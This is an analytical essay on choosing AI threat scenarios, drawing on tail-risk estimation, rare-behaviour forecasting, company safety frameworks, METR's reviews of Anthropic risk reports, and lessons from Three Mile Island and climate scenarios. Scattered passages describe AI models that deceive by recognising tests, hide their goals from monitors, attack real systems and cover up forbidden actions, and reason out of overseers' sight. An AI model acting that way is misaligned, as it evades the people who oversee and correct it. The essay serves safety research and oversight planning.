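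Navaie read ten alignment papers to see how common the problem is. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some detail. None cited an independent check of its main claim, whether a replication, an outside audit or outside testers. The estimates are very rough because there were only ten papers and Navaie alone judged them. The 95% interval for the share of papers reporting worst-case or adversarial results runs from 17% to 69%. The finding on independent checks is more informative, since even the upper end of its interval is 28%.

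Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for such research and wants the required evidence to grow with the severity of the possible failure. Navaie compares this to commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Flying alone can't establish that rate, because it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers rely on knowing how the parts fail and on backup systems. Navaie doesn't propose the same number for AI, because AI has no comparable record of failures and the systems keep changing.

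The upper limit of a model's capabilities can be hard to measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR could not establish an upper bound because it did not have enough hard tasks ready.

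METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model seemed to be roughly where the trend in earlier models would put it. So when the test for the extreme case reached its limit, METR relied partly on a forecast of what was typical. That is sensible, but it gives less protection against a model that is unexpectedly far above the trend, which is the case worst-case testing is meant to catch.

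### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Developers usually look for rare failures through adversarial training. A group of testers, called a red team, looks for inputs that make the AI behave badly, and the developers train the AI until those inputs no longer work. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how this can fail. Users may try things the red team didn't think of, or search harder than the red team did. An intelligent AI may also avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects it is in training.

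The center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Its example is an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A detector C equals 1 if the action would cause harm on a large scale and 0 otherwise. If D is the distribution of projects that people bring to the assistant, the goal is to estimate

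P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

If this probability is low enough, billions of samples may not contain a single catastrophe, but researchers can still estimate the probability from the structure of the network. Suppose the detector goes off only when an action is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and researchers find that the feature responsible for each one is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

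The estimate depends heavily on the features being independent. If a single cause, such as a malicious request, activates all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%. The center's researchers know this, and in one of their methods they try to describe the network's activity using features that are close to independent.

Another method works through the network one layer at a time. It first describes the possible inputs with a bell curve in many dimensions. The next layer distorts the curve, so the method replaces the result with a new bell curve that has the same averages and correlations. It repeats this until it reaches the output, then calculates the probability of a catastrophe from the final curve. Because each replacement matches only averages and correlations, the method can miss an unusually fat tail, the same problem Weitzman described in climate estimates.

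An estimate of how often an AI would act catastrophically could be useful without being accurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless AI will almost never take one by accident. A deceptive AI that almost always recognises its tests may still mistake one in a trillion for a real opportunity and act catastrophically. A method that could detect the difference between those two rates would expose the deceptive AI, even though no red team would catch it.

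The method is still unproven. In the center's experiments it did no better than importance sampling, an established technique that draws dangerous-looking inputs more often than they naturally occur and then gives each one less weight. The method also requires a detector that recognises nearly every catastrophe but still lets a useful AI work, and the center doesn't know how to build one.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took a more empirical approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each question in a small test, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour, such as helping to make a dangerous chemical. They found that the largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows, and they extrapolated it to as many as a thousand times more questions than they had tested. This method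 can detect risk even when the model gives no harmful answers during the test. A question with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer would normally count as a pass, as would one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the higher probability is a warning that harmful answers may appear when the model is widely used.

Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. Suppose the highest probability among 1,000 questions is 10^−8 and seems to grow tenfold each time the number of questions does. Among a million questions, the highest should then be 10^−5. If it actually grows by a factor of about 32 each time, the highest will be about 3 × 10^−4, or about 32 times the forecast. The method also assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. It can forecast rare failures on those kinds of questions, but not failures by a model that misbehaves only in situations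 absent from testing.

### How companies choose their threat scenarios

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

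Nine of the companies watch for two to four kinds of danger, usually from a list that includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Most don't explain why they chose these, but OpenAI and Meta say a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible.

These criteria lean towards rare disasters, since a risk only has to be plausible, not likely. But they can also exclude severe risks that are hard to measure. Christiano's slow loss of control might count as irreversible, but it would probably fail the second test, because it results from the difficulty of measuring what matters. Much of Barak's "hot mess" would probably fail too. The requirement is understandable, since a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure, but it may leave out the most likely failure. Cohere has excluded AI autonomy on related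 grounds, saying that studies of how likely such dangers are lack mature methods.

Stelling and colleagues scored risk modelling, the work of tracing how a capability could lead to harm, separately. Meta scored highest with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back to a scenario that could lead to it, then to the capabilities that scenario would require. One of its outcomes is an AI that breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.

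No company publishes a probability or a severity score for any of its scenarios. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company included a scenario because it expects it to happen or because it would be terrible, and they can't check whether the company is focusing on the scenarios with the largest expected loss.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a number, no one can say how many clean tests would be enough. If a company promised at most one failure of a certain kind in 100 million uses, everyone could see that 10,000 tests were too few to establish that rate.

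The lowest scores were for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet, where no company got more than 10%. Amazon and G42 say red teams may find new risks, but no company describes a process for looking for them. If much of the danger lies in a hundred small mechanisms, a list of four categories will probably miss some of them.

The scores measure what companies promised, not what they do. xAI came second on risk modelling but last on risk treatment, with 5%. In August 2025, it dropped its draft framework's specific capability thresholds from the final version, a month after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that earned its 34%. Mowshowitz reports a criticism that the new version drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei has defended the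 change as necessary for flexibility.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. One of the report's threat models is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low.

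According to Stelling and colleagues, arguments that an AI system is safe usually make one of three claims: the system is unable to do great harm, its developers can stop it, or it is unlikely to try. Anthropic uses all three. It argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all of its behaviour without anyone noticing.

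Anthropic bases the last claim on four kinds of evidence, namely experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. But a model that hides well enough to pass the alignment tests might have had predecessors that did the same, and then neither the tests nor the experience with earlier models would be reliable evidence. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

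In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

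They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because it makes the "low" rating less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic always reports a low risk correctly. A "low" rating would then reduce that chance to only about 9% if its methods miss a high risk 90% of the time, compared with about 1% if they miss it 10% of the time.

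The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or black out any part. It did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed after Anthropic's feedback.

METR had far more access when it assessed another threat model, in which AI automates research and development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

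METR had reached a similar split verdict earlier in the year. Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and its wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) also relied partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

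If nobody reports in the weeks after a model's release that it can automate a field of research, that is good evidence that it can't, because many people would have tried and some would have announced it. A lack of reported sabotage in those weeks is much weaker evidence that the model won't commit sabotage later. A model waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same record, and so would one that fails once in a billion uses.

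METR has the most confidence in the argument that Anthropic's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that argument will also be the first to fail. It won't hold for much longer if time horizons keep doubling every few months, and in June METR was already unable to set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to rest on its alignment and the safeguards around it, and METR found the evidence on these inadequate.

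## What nuclear safety and climate science learned from their scenarios

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether AI companies have chosen the right scenarios. Two older fields have faced the same choice and seen the results. American nuclear regulators concentrated on one dramatic accident scenario, and then a more ordinary accident destroyed a reactor. Climate scientists developed an extreme scenario that many people came to treat as a forecast.

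### The large pipe break

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are still radioactive. If it loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt and release radioactivity. Regulators therefore made companies plan for a design-basis accident, a hypothetical accident that a plant must withstand without endangering the public. The central example was a large cooling-water pipe suddenly breaking.

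According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

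In 1972 the same agency asked Norman Rasmussen of MIT to direct a more realistic assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years. They drew event trees, which start from one failure and branch depending on whether each safety system works. They also drew fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to broken parts or human errors.

In one of the two reactors analysed, about ten events a year, called transients, required a shutdown. Losing power from the grid is an ordinary example. The chance that the systems for removing the remaining heat would then fail was 1.6 in a million, so this path would melt the core about 16 times in a million years of operation. No other path to a melted core in that reactor was more likely. The estimate for all causes together was one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, most likely with no deaths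 outside the plant.

The study also found that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks and could have the same consequences, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) later pointed out. Regulators and industry had asked about the worst equipment failure, such as a broken main pipe. But a small leak that nobody stops can melt the same fuel, so the worst disaster doesn't necessarily begin with the worst equipment failure.

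Regulators still had good reason to worry about large disasters. By the study's figures, an accident that killed at least 1,000 people soon afterward was a tenth as likely as one that killed at least 100, so probability times death toll was the same for both. But regulators had no good reason to assume that a large pipe break would cause such a disaster.

Regulators made little use of the study. Critics attacked its calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary for playing down the uncertainty. A history from the agency says it accepted these findings and told its staff to be careful with such methods two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

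### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure, as designed, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The emergency cooling started automatically. The operators feared that the system was filling with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water level fell below much of the core, which suffered severe damage. If the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

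The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, found a "preoccupation" with large breaks and a belief that a plant able to handle those had little to fear from lesser accidents. A large break requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. A small leak develops slowly, which gives people time to help or to make things worse. The plant had good equipment for large breaks but had not prepared its operators for small leaks. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The training simulator could not reproduce what they saw, a rising water level with falling pressure.

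The licensing rules had similar gaps. Companies only had to analyse single failures, but at Three Mile Island two systems failed independently. Parts that did not count as "safety-related" were exempt from most of the checks. The relief valve did not count because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve did not count because the relief valve was in front of it.

The worst-case analysis sometimes gave the wrong answer for the milder case. The company and the regulators had agreed that after a large break, hydrogen would take weeks to build up in the containment building. In this much smaller accident, enough hydrogen for a burn or an explosion built up there within ten hours.

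Evacuation planning went wrong in another way. The rules required a plan only for the area where a very serious hypothetical accident would expose people to at least 25,000 millirems of radiation. That threshold was so high that the area extended only two miles from the plant. In the actual accident, no member of the public received more than about 70 millirems, yet officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away, and no community within five miles had an emergency plan.

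The radiation from Three Mile Island had a negligible effect on physical health, and the main harm to the public was severe but short-lived mental stress. The Kemeny Commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, most of it for repairs and replacement electricity. The *Reactor Safety Study* had left out both of these costs when it estimated property damage, so neither that estimate nor its figures for deaths gave much warning of an accident that killed nobody but was ruinous for the owner.

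Preparing for the large break was still useful. The emergency cooling came on as intended, and the plant's systems and buildings retained almost all the radioactive iodine. The Kemeny Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the leak lasted about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could be very serious under other circumstances and asked for clear instructions to operators. Nobody had sent those instructions by the time of the accident, thirteen months later.

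Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, stressed in his *Supplemental view* that experts had already analysed and predicted this type of accident. The commission itself concluded from the *Reactor Safety Study* that people should have expected one after more than 400 reactor-years of operation. It was presumably counting small leaks of this kind, because the study's rate for melted cores implies only about a 2% chance of one over 400 reactor-years. A better forecast would not have been enough, because regulators already had a forecast of the likely accident and still kept most of their attention on the unlikely one.

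### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

To model the future climate, scientists must assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. For years many of them used a set of scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. In this scenario, coal use roughly quintuples over the century.

RCP8.5 is a baseline scenario, meaning it assumes no new climate policy, and it was at the high end of the range of baselines. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that its developers intended it as a high-emissions scenario, but that scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual". Readers can easily turn "what could happen without climate policy" into "what will happen without climate policy", and then into "what will happen". The word "default" can mislead readers of AI threat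 models in the same way.

In the Nature comment *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked other researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that realistic baselines lead to better policy. Scientific American reported one of their concerns, that an unreasonable scenario can make international climate targets look less achievable than they are.

Other climate scientists were less persuaded by this criticism. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasted the critics' figure of about 3°C of warming with the 3 to 5°C that people usually cited from earlier projections. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think that changed much of substance.

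There are good reasons to keep running a very high-emissions scenario. The effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather. The climate may also react more strongly than expected, in which case lower emissions could still cause extreme warming. These reasons support using RCP8.5 as a stress test, but they don't justify labeling it "business as usual", which was the critics' main target.

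Two years later, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) complained in *Climate Endgame* that scientists were paying too little attention to the worst cases. They called the question of whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction "dangerously underexplored". They argued that sensible risk management has to include bad-to-worst cases, and that studying how such disasters would unfold could spur people to act.

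Climate science could overuse its most extreme scenario and also neglect catastrophe because RCP8.5 describes emissions and does not cover how a much hotter world might lead to famine, war or the collapse of states. In Rohin Shah's terms, it resembles a development model without a risk model. Researchers could run it many times and still learn little about the outcomes that worried Kemp and colleagues.

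### The newest climate scenarios

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill, Tebaldi and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the scenarios that climate modellers will use next. The high-warming scenarios are meant to explore extreme risks, the medium ones to follow current policy, and the low ones to match international agreements. The next major report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, will draw on these scenarios. It is expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

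The modellers dropped the old high emission levels as "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. According to the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, even the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. The highest scenario has lower emissions than its predecessor, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because nobody knows how strongly the climate will react. Most of the new scenarios give models emissions as input instead of fixed greenhouse gas concentrations, so the results reflect more of this uncertainty. Retiring RCP8.5 does not rule out a tail world in which emissions are typical but the climate is unusually sensitive.

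The old label kept causing trouble. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG!". The change also tempted people to exaggerate the progress so far. Compared with RCP8.5, policy and technology seem to have cut the expected warming in 2100 by 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues think the average baseline, with about 3.5°C of warming, is a much fairer comparison, and by that measure the cut is only about 0.7°C.

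Careful labels may not last, either. In September 2026, David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather called the new scenarios "forecasts" in the New York Times. Pielke Jr. (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, replied that the scenarios are not forecasts and accused the two of bringing RCP8.5 back by another route. One badly chosen word is weak evidence that they intended this, especially as they wrote in the same article that RCP8.5 was on its way out. But it shows how easily scenarios get called forecasts, since Hausfather had been warning against this confusion for six years.

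### Two lessons for AI threat models

Three Mile Island showed that a solution for the worst case covers milder cases only if they make the same demands on the same defences. The emergency cooling could replace water lost through a large break or a small leak. But operators had much more to do during a small leak, so training for a large break did not prepare them for one.

Shlegeris's argument that methods for the hard case also handle easier ones therefore needs checking for each part of a safety plan. Even an excellent system for instantly cutting off an escaping AI doesn't teach staff what to do when several models behave slightly oddly over a month and half the warnings are false. The catastrophes that Hobbhahn and Barak describe involve many failures at once, so a company that tests for one danger at a time could repeat the regulators' mistake.

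A tail scenario does harm when people label it as the expected one, as happened with RCP8.5. This mistake makes success look less achievable and ordinary progress look larger than it is. When someone corrects the label, opponents can present the correction as proof that the danger was never real. Press coverage of AI 2027's dates followed much the same pattern, although that scenario was never as far from what its authors expected.

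Neither lesson is a reason to stop studying extreme cases. Climate modellers kept a high scenario and explained its purpose. AI companies could likewise explain the purpose of including each threat in their safety frameworks.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

By 1975, commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and engineers knew from records how often pumps and valves failed. They could also check their judgement against events. Rasmussen's team had thought an electrical fire was unlikely to lead to a large release of radioactivity. When a large fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant, the team used it to estimate that fires might melt a core about a fifth as often as all other causes together. AI developers also have a growing list of incidents, some of which may be as useful as the one at Davis-Besse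 should have been. But AI systems keep changing, as Navaie points out, while reactor valves worked much the same way in 1979 as in 1975.

Physics also limits what can happen in a reactor. A reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, and a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, so the engineers could work backwards from melting. Climate scientists don't know exactly how sensitive the climate is, but they know that more greenhouse gas means more warming. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how much damage a misaligned system could do, and the possible catastrophes don't all require the same event, such as a core melting.

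The most important difference between a reactor and a scheming AI is that nothing inside a reactor chooses to fail when the operators are distracted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study did consider sabotage by people attacking a plant, and judged that it would be difficult and could do no more damage than the worst accident the study had calculated. But the study left sabotage out of its probability estimates because the team found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try. A scheming AI poses the same estimation problem from inside the system, and the damage it could do has no comparable physical limit.

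The nuclear lesson therefore applies best to AI failures that don't involve an adversary, such as Wentworth's "slop" or Barak's "hot mess". In those cases, as at Three Mile Island, frequent small faults deserve more study than their size suggests. A scheming AI would look for whatever gap remained, so how often a fault occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters.

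## How the choice divides research effort and money

The choice of scenario determines which AI safety research gets done, because time and money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. In nuclear safety, the same choice determined which equipment engineers built and which emergencies operators never practised.

### Which work suits which world

People who plan for the most likely world expect AI to become more capable and more widely used, and to fail mostly in undramatic ways, so they have reason to make models more reliable and to monitor those already in use. They also want AI to be honest when it helps with research, rather than produce what Wentworth calls slop, and they want institutions that can cope with accidents and attacks. People who plan for a rare disaster put more effort and money into theories of how to align a superintelligence, defences that still work if an AI is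 scheming, and plans for emergencies such as an AI copying itself out of a company.

| Work | Most useful if | Value in other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | AI fails by honest mistake | Low against a schemer, which would also look reliable |
| Honest research assistance | Companies ask AI to solve alignment | Moderate, since it speeds up other safety work |
| Monitoring models in use | Small faults are common and add up | High, since it may also catch a careless schemer |
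| Institutional resilience | A disaster has many causes | High, except after a complete takeover |
| Theory for superintelligence | Takeoff is fast and alignment is hard | Low for years, perhaps high later |
| Defences against scheming | AI hides its goals | Moderate, since some also stop ordinary misbehaviour |
| Emergency plans | Something goes badly wrong within days | Moderate, since staff can use them in smaller incidents |

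Whether a row describes a likely world depends on whose probabilities we use. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, so for him defences against scheming are preparation for a likely danger.

Some work is valuable on either view. Investigators who find out why a model broke into a system it shouldn't touch learn about ordinary failures, and they may also find the first good evidence of scheming. Tools that detect what a model is thinking but not writing down are useful for the same reasons. A funder who can't decide between the two views could start with this work, although there isn't enough of it to occupy the whole field.

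### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early example of a company planning for several scenarios at once, based on how hard alignment turns out to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in power. Anthropic's alignment work would then mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and the company might turn to helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it, so Anthropic would try to find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so Anthropic would collect evidence of this and warn others not to build one.

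The company called this a "portfolio approach". It expected research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, as the logistic curve also implies. It did not say how likely it thought each scenario was.

Anthropic's plan dealt sensibly with that uncertainty by seeking both better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of testing whether they had worked. If the techniques kept failing the tests, that would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario. But, as Anthropic acknowledged, a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, so it said that people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic world until they had sufficient evidence that they weren't. METR's October 2026 review found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, so by its own rule Anthropic still has to plan for the pessimistic scenario.

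Much of what followed concerns existing models. In late 2026, the Anthropic research team's page, *Alignment*, described training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and testing and managing unexpected behaviour. In October the team published examples of Claude behaving in unintended ways during evaluations and internal use.

The interpretability team changed more. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. In 2023, Anthropic thought that explaining networks in full mechanical detail might be the best bet if alignment was "medium-hard". On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from that goal over the past year. It now prefers work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

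One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Another is that the usual method of monitoring, reading the reasoning that models write down, may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already uses such translations to support some of its monitors, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

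Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems on the way to AGI and measuring progress by experiment.

The teams have changed how soon they want results more than which danger they want to prevent. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, classifies the older agenda as aimed at the "worst case", which could suggest that these decisions were a move from rare worlds to likely ones. But a monitor for thoughts that a model doesn't write down is also one of the better defences against scheming.

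The shift has a downside if powerful AI takes another ten years and turns out to need the deeper understanding that the teams have stopped pursuing. Shallow Review estimated that 100 to 200 full-time staff still work on reverse engineering, and each one who stays becomes more valuable as others leave.

### What funders say they are paying for

Two of the main funders of alignment research are Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the UK AI Security Institute. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reported that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The UK institute backs the Alignment Project as part of an international coalition that includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute, companies and philanthropists.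 The project's stated reason is that current methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow".

That reason would justify work on slop and work on scheming equally well, whether the danger is an expensive accident or extinction. The $336 million figure doesn't show which scenario the money is for either, because "alignment" covers nearly every row of the table above. To find out which world a funder is preparing for, someone would have to sort its grants by the failure each one is meant to prevent.

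A vague reason has some advantages for a funder. Governments and companies in a coalition can probably agree that today's methods aren't good enough, but they might never agree on which catastrophe to plan for. However, as with the companies' safety frameworks, if the funder doesn't state a scenario or a probability, nobody can tell whether it neglected a danger deliberately or by oversight.

### Why a field should spread out and a person should not

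In the three-world example, the next unit of effort had an expected benefit of 0.014 in the likely world, 0.025 in the middle world and 0.010 in the rare one. If these figures stayed the same as more effort was added, all effort should go to the middle world. In practice, the first researchers take the most promising projects, so later ones achieve less.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort in a world adds the same benefit. The benefit of x units of effort is then w·ln(x), where w is the figure for that world, and one more unit adds about w/x. The best division of a budget makes w/x equal in every world, since otherwise we could gain by moving some effort from one world to another. Each world's share is therefore proportional to its w. The three figures add up to 0.049, so the likely world should get 0.014/0.049, or 29% of the budget, the middle world 51% and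 the rare world 20%.

These shares depend on how fast returns diminish. If the benefit grows with the square root of effort instead, the shares are proportional to the squares of the figures, and the budget splits into 21%, 68% and 11%. Nobody has measured which curve fits alignment research better. Under either curve, the field should work on all three worlds.

Spreading effort also makes errors less harmful. In the earlier example, a better method raised the rare world's figure from 0.010 to 0.050. With constant returns, the whole budget would have to move from the middle world to the rare one. With logarithmic returns, the rare world's share would rise from 20% to 56%. That is still a large change, but a field that had missed the new method would already have some people working on the rare world.

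If a field had 100 people, with 29 working on the likely world, 61 on the middle one and 10 on the rare one, one more person would add 0.00048 in the likely world, 0.00041 in the middle world and 0.00100 in the rare world. The newcomer should therefore work on the rare world full time, rather than for a fifth of their time, and so should about the next ten. A single person hardly changes the returns, so they never reach a point where they should switch. The need for expertise strengthens the case for specializing, because someone who divides their time among three subjects has to learn all three.

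Once the field is balanced, an extra person of average ability adds the same amount in every area, so the choice of area depends on talent. Someone who is three times as good at theory as at monitoring should do theory, even if they think it addresses an unlikely world.

Toby Ord reaches the same view about timelines in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He returns to his comparison with a town near a volcano. If an eruption could come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, and if it could come in ten years, the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. He thinks a government has to prepare for both possibilities, while an individual can pick one as long as they don't assume everyone should choose the same. Ord accepts most of Greenblatt's reasons for focusing on an early arrival, but he thinks they apply to some people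 much more than to others. For example, he thinks a civil servant with a good chance of a senior post in AI policy by 2035 shouldn't give up that career because AI might come first.

Someone needs to keep track of this division of labour, because if a hundred people notice the same gap and all move to fill it, they create a new imbalance. Ord suggests that some people should look at the field as a whole and redirect those who have equally good options. A funder that supplies much of a field's money is well placed to do this and has to think about the whole portfolio, whereas a small donor can look for what the large funders have missed. Forethought divides the work in this way when it advises funders to plan for later dates than experienced researchers do.

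### Plans that minimise regret

Ord thinks fear of looking foolish helps keep people away from slow projects. He imagines finishing a book manuscript after three and a half years, then seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is still typesetting it. He would wish he had done something else. But he thinks "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" is a bad way to make decisions, because a project that was likely to succeed can have been the right choice even if it fails.

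People also tend to overlook the regret that choosing quicker projects could bring. Yoshua Bengio is trying to develop a safer approach to AI, which may take years. If powerful AI comes next year, the work may be wasted. But suppose that in eight years governments are considering whether to delay superintelligence. They may be more willing to do so if they expect to get the benefits later by a safer route. If nobody has worked on one, they may decide to accept the risk, and the people who chose quicker projects will have reason to regret their choice.

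Ord says that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding by such feelings. That is almost right, but decision theorists do study a more careful rule called minimax regret. For each option, you work out how much worse it could turn out than the best alternative, and then choose the option for which this largest regret is smallest. Suppose two projects would do this much good:

| Project | Powerful AI comes early | Powerful AI comes late |
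|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 4 |

The slow project's largest regret is 5, if AI comes early, and the quick project's is 3, if AI comes late, so the quick project is better by minimax regret. This would be true even if the chance of early AI were one in a thousand, because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. By expected value, the slow project is better whenever that chance is below 37.5%.

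Ord's criticism is convincing to anyone with even a rough idea of the probabilities, because the rule ignores that information. It is less convincing to people who think the probabilities are meaningless and so need some other way to choose.

### Resilience whichever view is right

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. They also doubt that a compromise between treating AI as a potential superintelligence and treating it as a normal technology would work, because the two views can lead to opposite policies. If superintelligence is the danger, governments may want to keep powerful AI in very few hands, a policy called nonproliferation. If AI is a normal technology, the greater danger is that people and companies will use it against others, and nonproliferation increases that danger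 by concentrating power. Releasing models openly spreads power but might let a superintelligence get out of control.

Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. They sort the measures into four groups, and they describe the first three as "no regret" policies that help whatever happens:

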